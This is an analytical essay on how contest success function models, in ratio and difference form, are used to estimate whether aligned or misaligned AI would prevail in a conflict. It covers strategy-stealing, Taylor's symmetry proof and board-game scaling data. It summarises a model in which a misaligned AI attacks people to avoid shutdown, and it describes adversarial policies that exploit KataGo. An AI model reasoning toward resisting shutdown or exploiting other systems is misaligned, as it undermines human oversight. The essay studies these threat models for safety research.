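# Where static contest success function models mislead about AI conflict

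## What a contest success function is and what it predicts

A contest success function is a formula that turns the resources each side commits to a conflict into that side's chance of winning, or into its share of whatever the sides are fighting over. Economists use these formulas to study lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns and wars, and some writers on advanced AI use them too. For example, if some future AI systems turn against human interests while most do not, the formula converts the computing power on each side into a probability that the well-behaved systems prevail. That probability is high if the well-behaved systems hold most of the computing power.

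Whether anyone should believe the probability is another matter, and it depends on choices that the modeller makes before doing any arithmetic.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. An aligned system acts for people's interests, and the aligned side is all such systems together with the people they serve. A misaligned system acts against people's interests, and the misaligned side is all such systems.

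### The ratio form and the reference case

The formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who was studying rent-seeking, which is the effort people spend on winning favours, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing anything. Tullock's model was a lottery. According to Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, he meant it to fit a court trial or "any other two-party conflict", and economists still use it as their standard benchmark. According to the survey *The theory of contests*, a model of this kind needs a list of contenders, the actions open to each, a prize, and a contest success function, which links the actions to each contender's chance of getting the prize.

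Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, carried the idea over to military combat, strikes and even quarrels between siblings. For two sides, Tullock's version looks like this:

p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

F1 and F2 are the amounts that the two sides commit to the fight, p1 is side 1's chance of winning, and side 2's chance is 1 − p1. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. Economists call this the ratio form because the chances depend on F1 and F2 only through their ratio. When m equals 1, the contest is a plain raffle in which each unit of resources counts as one ticket.

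In the reference case, aligned AI systems have 90 units of compute and misaligned ones have 10. Both sides commit everything, and m is 1. The aligned side holds 90 of the 100 tickets, so its chance of winning is 90%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they let us see how much each modelling choice changes the answer.

The 90% can be either the aligned side's chance of winning the whole prize, with a 10% chance of getting nothing, or its guaranteed share, with the misaligned side keeping the other tenth. Hirshleifer allowed both readings, and recent papers differ in which they use. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) awards each player a fraction of the prize, which suits market competition or spending on cybersecurity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries racing towards superintelligence, treats the output as a probability of victory. Garfinkel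 and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, point out that a player who cares only about the average payoff will value the two arrangements equally in advance, even though the actual outcomes can differ greatly. Relying on that equivalence is risky when losing might mean extinction.

Decisiveness, m, sets how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. With 90 units against 10, the aligned side has a 75% chance of winning when m is 0.5 and a 98.8% chance when m is 2.

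In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) interpret m using a model in which each side's performance is its military capacity multiplied by a random shock, and the side that performs better wins. For one family of shocks, the chances of winning follow the ratio form exactly, and a higher m means the shocks matter less. As m approaches zero, luck decides the outcome and two opponents have even chances whatever their capacities, while as m grows without limit, the side with more capacity always wins.

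The literature has several other names for m. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter", and Garfinkel and Skaperdas call it "effectiveness". In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) call it the "technology parameter" and describe contests as "rich-rewarding" when m is at least 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is lower. The reference case sets m to 1 for convenience, because there are few measurements of it even for ordinary wars.

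### The difference form

Hirshleifer's main purpose in 1989 was to argue that the ratio form is not the only reasonable choice. One can instead let the chance of winning depend on how many more units one side commits than the other. The usual formula for this difference form is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (F2 − F1)))

A larger k makes a given advantage count for more, as a larger m does in the ratio form. Even when the two forms agree on one case, they can disagree on nearly every other. With k at about 0.0275, the difference form also gives the aligned side 90% in the reference case. The table uses the same k with different amounts.

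| Aligned against misaligned units | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k ≈ 0.0275 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 against 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 180 against 20 | 90% | 99% |
| 45 against 5 | 90% | 75% |
| 190 against 110 | 63% | 90% |
| 90 against 0 | 100% | 92% |

So if both sides double their compute, the odds stay the same under the ratio form, but under the difference form the side with more compute becomes almost certain to win. Knowing only that the aligned side has nine times as much compute is enough to calculate the odds with the ratio form, while the difference form requires the absolute size of the gap.

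The last row was important to Hirshleifer. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything, while under the difference form it keeps something. He thought keeping something was realistic, since even an unresisted conqueror has trouble finding and extracting all the spoils. In his view, the ratio form suits a fight under close to ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. The difference form suits a fight with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted.

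Military writers have long held that extra troops matter most when the two armies are nearly equal. The difference form has this property because its curve is steepest where F1 equals F2, but the ratio form lacks it. In the ratio form at m = 1, each additional unit adds less than the one before it, from the start. At m = 3, the gains grow at first but begin to shrink once a side's chance of winning reaches one in three. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, gives this mismatch with military experience as the reason for studying the difference form in full.

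Ewerhart found a wider range of equilibria under the difference form than the ratio form produces. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change by itself. Peace, where neither side commits anything, is never an equilibrium under the ratio form, because either side could then seize the whole prize with a tiny effort. Under the difference form, peace can be an equilibrium, and so can submission, where only one side commits effort. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units, and the other commits none but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. Ewerhart adds war, in which both sides vary their effort unpredictably, and insurgency, in which the stronger side commits a steady amount while the weaker side usually commits little or nothing and occasionally overcommits.

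Nearly everyone still uses the ratio form, largely because it is easier to work with. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest this reason, noting that for several standard models the difference form has no equilibrium in which each side picks one amount and sticks to it. Ease of use is a good reason to choose the ratio form for proving theorems, but a weaker one for predicting who would win.

### When each side chooses how hard to fight

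The reference case assumes that all the compute goes to the conflict. Real sides would have to decide whether to do that, because compute used for fighting cannot also run a hospital or design a drug. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* describes two main ways of making a living: producing things and trading them, or taking what others have produced (and guarding what one already has). The answer changes a good deal once each side can divide its resources between the two.

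Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out the standard model. Call the two sides' resources R1 and R2. Side 1 puts F1 into fighting and the rest, R1 − F1, into production. Side 2 does likewise. Everything both sides produce goes into one pot:

Y = (R1 − F1) + (R2 − F2)

The contest then determines who gets the pot, or how the sides split it. The pot is everything there is to take, whichever side produced it. On average, side 1 can expect to get p1 × Y. It picks F1 to make that amount as large as possible, taking F2 as given, and side 2 picks F2 the same way.

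Consider what one more unit of fighting does for side 1. It raises p1 slightly, and side 1 gains that increase times the whole pot. It also removes one unit from the pot, but side 1 would on average have received only the fraction p1 of that unit. Side 1 should keep shifting resources into fighting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

(increase in p1 per unit of F1) × Y = p1

With m = 1, the increase in p1 per unit is F2 / (F1 + F2)^2, and p1 itself is F1 / (F1 + F2). Put both in and multiply through, and the condition for side 1 becomes

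F2 × Y = F1 × (F1 + F2)

By the same steps, the condition for side 2 is

F1 × Y = F2 × (F1 + F2)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one gives F2/F1 = F1/F2, which for positive amounts holds only if F1 and F2 are equal. So both sides put the same amount, F, into fighting, and that amount does not depend on which of them is richer. Either condition then reduces to Y = 2F. Y is also R1 + R2 − 2F, so F = (R1 + R2) / 4, which is a quarter of the two sides' combined resources.

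Suppose the aligned side has 70 units of resources and the misaligned side has 30. Each puts 25 into fighting and the rest into production, so the aligned side produces 45 and the misaligned side produces 5. They fight over the combined output of 50. Because they fight equally hard, each can expect to get 25, even though they started with a 70:30 split of resources.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) named this result the paradox of power and explained that it arises because the poorer side has reason to fight harder. Suppose the same two sides each start with half their resources in fighting, 35 units for the aligned side and 15 for the misaligned side, so that the aligned side gets 70% of a pot of 50. If the aligned side moves one more unit from production to fighting, it gains about 0.3 units from its larger share but loses 0.7 from the lower production, so it would do better to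 cut back. The misaligned side would gain about 0.7 units from the same move and lose only 0.3, because most of what it stops producing would have gone to its rival.

The reference case is more lopsided than 70:30, and there the argument runs into a limit. The misaligned side would like to commit 25 units, but it has only 10. It commits all 10 and produces nothing. The aligned side then faces F2 = 10 and a pot of 90 − F1, so its condition becomes

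10 × (90 − F1) = F1 × (F1 + 10)

or F1² + 20 F1 − 900 = 0. The positive solution is about 21.6. The aligned side's chance is therefore 21.6 out of 31.6, or about 68%. The compute, the formula and the value of m are all the same as before, and 90% has become 68%. The pot has shrunk from a possible 100 units to about 68, of which the misaligned side can expect 21.6, more than twice what it started with.

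According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, an even split requires the poorer side to have more than m/(m + 2) times the richer side's resources. At m = 1 that is a third, so with 100 units in total the split stays even up to 75 against 25. Hirshleifer called this levelling the strong form of the paradox. Beyond 75:25 only the weak form remains, in which the gap in proceeds is narrower than the gap in resources. At m = 1, the poorer side's share of the proceeds is then the square root of its fraction of the resources. A side with 10% of the compute gets about 32%, and a side with 1% gets 10%. To get the 90% share from the reference case, the aligned side would need 99 of the 100 units.

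Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, cite Vietnam as a war in which a small nation beat a large one, and their laboratory subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicts. But the exact levelling depends partly on the simple way the model adds up output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the levelling may not hold when each side's contribution to production has diminishing returns.

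In the model, a difference in productivity can tilt the result further. Suppose both sides have 50 units of compute, but each of the aligned side's units produces four times as much as one of the misaligned side's. The aligned side then gives up much more output for each unit it puts into fighting, so it commits only about 21 units while the misaligned side commits about 42. The misaligned side gets two-thirds of the pot despite being less productive. This result is uncomfortable if aligned systems are busy running most of the economy.

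The reference case can still be defended if the prize is large enough. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyse a contest over an external prize of fixed value, in which each side's effort counts against its payoff. If the prize is worth 100 units of compute, the 90:10 contest has the same result as above, with the aligned side committing 21.6 units against 10. The aligned side commits more as the prize grows. At 1,000 units, ten times both sides' combined compute, it commits all 90 and its chance of winning returns to 90%. A conflict over humanity's future might well be worth that much. A modeller who uses the phrase "all committed" should therefore state the assumption that the stakes are this high and that the aligned side recognises them in time.

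### How decisiveness limits the paradox

Summaries often leave out Hirshleifer's qualification that the richer side gains relative to its starting position once the conflict is decisive enough. The next table applies this to a conflict of 90 units against 10, using the pot of joint output from the standard model. The misaligned side commits all 10 of its units in every row.

| Decisiveness m | Aligned side's chance, everything committed | Aligned units put into fighting by choice | Aligned side's chance, each side choosing |
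|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 16.2 | 56% |
| 1 | 90% | 21.6 | 68% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 22.4 | 83% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 20.8 | 90% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 19.2 | 93% |

The misaligned side ends with more than the tenth it began with until m rises just above 3, after which it ends with less. The aligned side doesn't need to fight much harder to bring about this reversal. It commits about a fifth of its resources or a little more in every row from m = 1 upward, and a high m gives its moderate advantage in committed units a large effect on the outcome.

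Two people could therefore agree that the aligned side holds 90% of the compute and that the ratio form applies, yet one could put that side's chance of winning at 56% and the other at 99.98%. They would disagree only about m and about whether the sides commit all their resources to the fight.

### Four assumptions behind the number

Every figure so far, whether 90% or 68%, rests on four assumptions.

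Each side is assumed to be a unitary actor, meaning that it behaves like a single decision maker with a single goal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas make this assumption explicitly in their basic models and leave the problems of collective action for later. In the reference case, it means that all 90 aligned units really are aligned and that someone can direct them together.

In these models, the prize is fixed and divisible. Fighting can shrink it, but a unit of it is worth the same whoever wins, and the sides could in principle divide it in any proportion. Without these assumptions, a 90% share of the prize and a 90% chance of winning it are no longer interchangeable.

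The model is static, which means that the technology (decisiveness, productivity and the value of a unit of compute in a fight) does not change, and that each side chooses once, at the same time as the other. Sorokin and Matros list this as the first caveat about their own model, which compares different environments and does not follow a race through its phases.

Finally, resources are the only input. Hirshleifer assumed that a unit of resources was equally effective for either side, and mentioned in passing that each side could have its own coefficient. Jia and Skaperdas are more careful. Their formula uses military capacity, which each side builds from labour, machines and skill, possibly in different ways. Ninety units of compute against ten is a ratio of inputs, and inferring a ratio of fighting strength from it requires an argument that the formula does not contain.

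## How contest models enter arguments about AI

Several models of AI development use contest success functions. In most of them, the contestants are companies or countries racing to build the technology, and a misaligned AI appears only as an accident that could ruin everyone. The claim that aligned systems with most of the compute would probably prevail rests instead on an informal argument about copying an opponent's strategy.

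### Races between developers and between states

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how the price of compute affects developers' spending on safety. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between making its system safer and making it perform better. With two developers, the first one's chance of winning the race is its share of their total performance:

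q1 = P1 / (P1 + P2)

This is the ratio form with m = 1, but its input is performance, P = B × X^β, where X is the compute spent on performance and B and β are constants. If both developers have the same B and β, substituting this formula gives a ratio form in compute, with β in place of m. In one of the paper's illustrations β is 0.5, so a developer spending 90 units of compute on performance against a rival's 10 would win 75% of the time.

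In this model, a disaster harms every developer, whoever wins. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough compute subsidy to a single developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because a developer far ahead of its rivals no longer needs to cut corners. The result doesn't show that a big compute advantage defeats dangerous AI.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the difference form for two states racing towards superintelligence. When both follow the same policy, the leading state's chance of winning is

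P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is "technological uncertainty", so that 1/σ plays the part of k. A lead of 0.22 gives the front-runner a 90% chance if σ is 0.1 and a 75% chance if σ is 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses gets an extra boost. Between states of equal capability, the racer beats the pauser 82% of the time at the lower σ and 68% at the higher. In return, a racing winner runs a 15% risk of losing control of its system, at a cost that both states bear.

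Two features of this function would cause problems for anyone who borrowed it. Δ combines computing power, research progress and GDP without a rule for adding them up. And σ is supposed to capture doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, yet the two states' chances always sum to 1, so a higher σ makes the race more even without making it more likely that nobody wins. The authors point out that their game has only one move and that they treat each state as a single rational actor.

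Two other papers from 2026 use logistic functions for commercial competition. In an example in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms earns a share of a prize that depends on how far its technology is ahead of its rival's. The output is a share of profits, with no winner or loser. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the paper's starkest example of one is loss of control over AI.

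*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs whose odds of winning a prize depend on when each reaches a very advanced level of AI. Gan did not measure how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds. He chose the value that makes the labs in the model put half their compute into research, as he had assumed racing labs would. If the final stretch of development takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value produces that behaviour. This is a reasonable way to explore a scenario, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative, but it would be a mistake to use the fitted value in another model as though it were an observation.

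### Models of conflict with misaligned AI

There appears to be no published model that applies Hirshleifer's full set-up, with its choice between production and fighting, to aligned and misaligned AI.

The nearest model is probably the one in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023). It describes a conflict between two groups of people, a movement to stop AI from replacing people and a movement to prevent such restrictions. Each movement consists of several equal parts, which fight one at a time against the other movement's parts. The odds of winning a battle are the ratio of the two parts' strengths raised to the power 1/R, where R measures randomness. This is the ratio form with 1/R as the decisiveness. After each battle the front moves one part into the loser's territory, and a movement wins the conflict once it has pushed through all of its opponent's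 parts.

Park and Tegmark's formula gives some odd results for a side with nine times its opponent's strength. In the four cases below, the decisiveness R is 1, each side's total resources are fixed, and the weaker side stays in one piece. If the stronger side is also in one piece, it wins the single battle 90% of the time. If it splits into three parts, it wins the conflict 97.5% of the time, because it can lose a battle without losing the conflict. With nine parts its chance of winning is back to 90%, and with 18 it is 50%. Park and Tegmark proved that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent, but a side this far ahead does better with a few parts.

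In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models a misaligned AI that can fight people for control, but he assumes that any attempt succeeds. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step. If it cooperates, people may shut it down at any time. If it attacks, it loses some reward once and is safe from then on. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's, cooperation is worth about 50 units to it and an attack is worth 99 units minus the lost reward. The AI therefore attacks if it would lose less than about 49 units by doing so.

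A contest success function would change that conclusion. If a failed attack left the AI with nothing, even an attack that used no resources would be worth making only if its chance of success were above about 51%. A misaligned AI with the reference case's 10% chance of success would keep cooperating.

Other models also leave out this kind of contest or focus on something else. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an agent with stronger technology can take everything from an agent with weaker technology, which is the result the ratio form gives as m grows without limit, and weaker agents cannot form coalitions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyzes when a misaligned superintelligence would rather trade with people than steal from them, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and AI systems bargaining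 over shares.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, gives the closest published argument for the reference case's 90%, though the argument is informal. Suppose that people, with the help of aligned AI, control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. The people can divide themselves into 99 groups, each with as much as the misaligned AI has, and each group can copy the AI's strategy. All 100 players then have equal resources and the same strategy, so each should expect 1% of the influence over the future, and people as a whole should expect 99%.

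The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. People need flexible influence, which is useful for many different goals, because they have not yet worked out what they want in the long run.

The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in certain symmetric games cannot be guaranteed a win. If a winning strategy existed for the second player, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it too, and both players would win, which is impossible. In the discussion under the post, Christiano explained that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure the misaligned AI had used to find its strategy. He did not mean that it would literally copy its opponent's moves,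 which the game theory argument does not involve either. He also said that he meant the assumption as a premise to grant when arguing that a particular AI design would turn out acceptably.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano's reasoning is based on a proof by Jessica Taylor in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the shares depend only on the actions and not on who takes them, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

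Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, provided it knows how the opposing coalition chooses its actions.

To apply the proof to the reference case, we treat each unit of compute as a player, so k is 10. The 90 aligned players form nine groups of ten, and each group picks its actions independently, by the same method as the ten misaligned players. This makes ten identical groups, which must get equal shares on average because the game is symmetric. The misaligned group therefore gets a tenth, and the aligned groups get the other nine-tenths.

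The ratio form with m = 1 gives the same answer, because it works like a raffle, where a ticket's chance does not depend on who holds the others. With other values of m, it matters whether the aligned groups compete separately or together. Ten separate contestants with 10 units each have a one in ten chance apiece whatever m is, so the nine aligned ones have a combined chance of 90%. If those nine pool their 90 units and enter as a single contestant, their chance is below 90% when m is below 1 and above 90% when m is above 1. An aligned side that can choose how to organise itself therefore has at least a 90% chance, and may do better by uniting.

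The guarantee is weaker for some majorities. A side with 60% of the players has more than half but less than two-thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only half the prize, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible. Imagine five players who start with a fifth of the prize each and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour must pay a tenth of the prize to each player who chose the other one. Two allies who always choose different colours will gain, since one collects from the larger group while the other pays the smaller. The other three players start with 60% of the prize and can end with at most 50%.

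Taylor also pointed out that a copied action may be useless to the copier, because the right way to gather resources depends on where one is and what one already has. The majority needs to copy the opponent's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor thought it unclear how anyone would do that. Coordination is less of a worry, because the proof requires the majority to coordinate only within groups the size of its opponent.

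### The debate over the assumption

Christiano's post lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on it, sorted nine of them under three headings.

Some goals make it easier to gain influence. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose achievement is easy to check. Simple goals are easier to coordinate around, and some values are easier to argue for. A misaligned AI might have goals with all these advantages, in which case a group of people with equal resources could not gain as much influence.

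The contest may also not be zero-sum, although Taylor's proof requires it to be. A group could threaten to destroy things of value as a bargaining tactic, or might want others to have less. Small groups have less reason than large ones to contribute to public goods, such as keeping the risk of extinction low, but they benefit as much as anyone when large groups provide them.

Finally, people want things other than long-term influence. They want to stay alive, to stay in touch with the rest of the world without being manipulated or driven mad, and to satisfy many ordinary desires. Christiano thought that caring less about the long term would give misaligned AI a one-time advantage but leave the logic of strategy-stealing intact. In the reference case, if the aligned side used half its compute for the present, it would have 45 units in the contest against 10, and its chance of winning would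 fall from 90% to 82%. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

Christiano thought the assumption was mostly true, but some readers thought his list made a persuasive case that it is mostly false.

Christiano's aligned AI is supposed to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it stays open to correction and serves what its user wants in the near term. Dai's main objection was that people make mistakes about what will help them later and cannot follow every subtle plan, so an AI that respects its user's mistakes should lose ground to a misaligned AI that plans for the long term without that restraint.

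Christiano answered that Dai was reading "short-term preferences" too narrowly. He meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", interpreted as the user would on reflection, rather than instructions such as starting a car company. If the user expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful, the user's AI would do better to gather those.

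Dai responded with an example from chess. Someone playing a superhuman program may know that the program is gaining better positions, but this knowledge doesn't help unless the player hands every decision to another program that plays just to win. Christiano had already said that he would not have much time to continue, and the exchange did not resolve the point.

Dai seems more convincing on this point. Christiano's reply works if an aligned AI can do all the planning itself and still remain under its user's control, but achieving both is a large part of the alignment problem. A modeller who gives both sides' compute equal weight therefore assumes that this part of the problem is already solved.

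### Questions to ask of a contest model

The models and arguments above use similar mathematics to answer quite different questions.

| Source | Contestants | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | AI developers | Performance, produced from compute | Chance of winning the race |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Two states | Lead in capability | Chance of winning the race |
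| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Lead in technology | Share of a prize |
| Gan | AI labs | Arrival dates | Odds of winning a commercial prize |
| Park and Tegmark | Two movements of people | Strength of each part | Chance of winning one battle |
| Christiano | People with aligned AI, and misaligned AI | Share of resources | Expected share of future influence |

The contestants in the race models are two developers or two states. Both could be building systems that turn out to be misaligned, so neither corresponds to the aligned side. Putting 90 and 10 into a formula from one of these models therefore gives the odds between the two developers or states.

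A contest model's result depends on which inputs the modeller chose and how they translate into whatever decides the contest. Compute, performance and a lead measured in months are not interchangeable. For example, if performance grows as the square root of compute, a ninefold advantage in compute is only a threefold advantage in performance.

A contest model's output might be the chance of winning a battle, the chance of winning the whole conflict, or an average share of the prize. Winning may not even be a good outcome. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, if both states race and the front-runner has a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence first, its chance of reaching it first and keeping control is only 76.5%.

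## Turning compute into fighting strength

Compute helps a side in a conflict only as far as that side can turn it into better plans and more effective action. The reference case skips this conversion and puts 90 and 10 straight into the formula. Board games offer some of the best evidence on this conversion, because researchers can train hundreds of players on different amounts of compute and count their wins.

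### Compute and winning in board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that starts from random play and improves by playing against itself. Jones varied the board size, neural network size and length of training, saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training, and had each pair of snapshots play each other 1,024 times.

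Over much of the range, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. The ratio form with m = 1 gives the same figure, since 2 / (2 + 1) is two-thirds. This is evidence for setting m = 1, which a modeller might otherwise do only for convenience.

Jones also described a simple model that produces the two-thirds figure, and credited Paul Christiano, who wrote the strategy-stealing post, with pointing it out. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. In the reference case there would be 100 numbers, each equally likely to be the highest, and the aligned side would hold 90 of them. This is Tullock's raffle, where each ticket is a unit of compute, which gives one try at finding a good strategy, and the side that finds the best strategy wins. Jones thought the match with Hex might be a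 coincidence and wanted to see whether other games behaved the same way.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, tried two other games, and they also showed how the results relate to the ratio form. Both studies measured playing strength with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If r1 and r2 are two players' ratings, the first player's chance of winning is

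p1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((r2 − r1)/400))

This is the difference form, with ratings as the inputs. But in these games a player's rating rises with the logarithm of its compute, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of points (about 500 in Hex). Substituting that into the Elo formula gives

p1 = C1^α / (C1^α + C2^α)

where C1 and C2 are the two players' training compute and α is the number of points per tenfold increase, divided by 400. This is the ratio form, with α as the decisiveness. So the choice between the ratio form and the difference form is partly a choice of units. One modeller could use compute and the ratio form, another could use ratings and the difference form, and they would get identical odds.

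Neumann and Gros trained their agents on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. The exponent was 0.55 in both games. From Jones's Hex data they calculated an exponent of roughly 1.3, above the 1 that the two-thirds rule implies. They did not know why Hex differed. The cause could be the game or the networks, which became both deeper and wider in Jones's experiments but only wider in theirs.

With an exponent of 0.55, a player with twice the compute wins 59% of the time, and the aligned side's chance of winning in the reference case is 77%. With an exponent of 1.3, these figures rise to 71% and 95%. Only the game differs between the two cases, and each side's compute stays the same.

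The exponent also depends on which resource is measured. When Neumann and Gros gave every agent ample training and varied only the size of the network, the exponent was about 0.88. A player with a network nine times as large as its opponent's would therefore win 87% of the time, compared with 77% for a player with nine times the compute.

All the compute figures refer to training. Jones gave every agent the same amount of look-ahead search during the games, but found in a separate experiment that more of either training or search can make up for less of the other. An agent with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. In the reference case, the two sides might be running copies of the same model. Their training compute would then be equal, and 90 and 10 could refer only to the compute each side has for running the model. Jones's trade-off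 implies an exponent of about 1.1 for search in Hex, which would put the aligned side at 92%. But search only improves one player's choice of moves, while a side in a real conflict could also use its compute to run more AI systems at once.

The formula also stops applying when agents have too little compute or more than they need. A Hex agent needs a minimum amount of compute before it does any better than random play, and once it plays perfectly, more compute adds nothing. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If a conflict were decided by tasks that both sides could already do perfectly, or by tasks too hard for either side to make any progress on, a ninefold advantage in compute would make no difference.

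More resources can make a player worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that agents for checkers and Oware, a traditional African board game, improved as their networks grew and then abruptly got weaker. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions recur often in training. The larger networks got better at these late positions, which matter little, and worse at the important early ones. Agents with different training settings achieved higher ratings in Oware, so the larger networks had not reached perfect play. The ratio form and the difference form both assume that a side never lowers its chance of winning by committing more. That is probably a safe assumption for an organisation that can notice a bad investment and reverse it.

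### When one side gets more from each unit

The games in these studies were contests between agents that had learned in the same way. Two sides in a real conflict might get quite different amounts of fighting strength from a unit of compute, which is what effectiveness measures. To include it, we can multiply the misaligned side's commitment by a number e, its effectiveness relative to the aligned side's:

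p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + (e × F2)^m)

If the misaligned side gets twice as much fighting strength from each unit of compute, e is 2 and its 10 units count as 20. With m = 1, the aligned side's chance of winning falls from 90% to 90/110, or 82%.

In the random-draw model, a multiplier of two means that the misaligned side draws twice for each unit and keeps the higher number. Its ten units then give it 20 draws, so the aligned side's chance of holding the highest number is again 90 out of 110.

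The table shows the aligned side's chance in the reference case for several values of e and for the exponents from the board games.

| Relative effectiveness of a misaligned unit | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 58% | 64% | 68% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 39% | 31% | 26% |

When e is 9, it cancels the aligned side's advantage in compute, and the exponent m has no effect. Above 9, a higher exponent hurts the aligned side. A modeller who raises m to reflect how decisive superior AI might be therefore also makes errors in e more consequential.

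Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, a dissertation that estimates contest success functions from battles, puts the effectiveness multiplier outside the exponent, so that it multiplies F2^m instead of F2. The two versions are identical when m is 1. But when m is 3.42, Hwang's estimate for the Second World War, a multiplier of 2 inside the exponent has the same effect as a multiplier of 10.7 outside it. Anyone who borrows an effectiveness figure therefore needs to know which version it came from.

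Several disputes about strategy-stealing are about the value of e. Wei Dai's objection about AI systems that respect their users' mistakes, for example, amounts to a claim that e is above 1. Oversight has a similar effect. If the aligned side used a third of its compute to check its own systems, it would have 60 units left for the contest and an 86% chance of winning. But e could also be below 1, because a misaligned side without good engineers or reliable electricity might get much less from each unit of compute than the aligned side does.

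Military analysts face a similar problem with human armies. In a report for the US Defense Department's Office of Net Assessment, Posen, Bader and colleagues (1991) noted that a computer model of combat must explicitly represent quality to describe everything that influences the outcome. Military analysts can at least study existing armies, whereas a modeller of AI conflict has to guess how effective unbuilt systems will be, and that effectiveness may change as the systems improve.

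### Weak players that beat a champion

Even with a multiplier, the formula assumes that each side has the same strength against every opponent. Experiments with the game of Go have produced a counterexample.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tried to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player. Training KataGo had taken over 15,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one specialised processor). The researchers trained programs, which they called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but practised against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

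Wang and colleagues' first adversary trained for about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the GPU-days used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

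So they repeated the attack on the patched version. This took 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14% of KataGo's training compute, and produced an adversary with a different method. The new adversary draws KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

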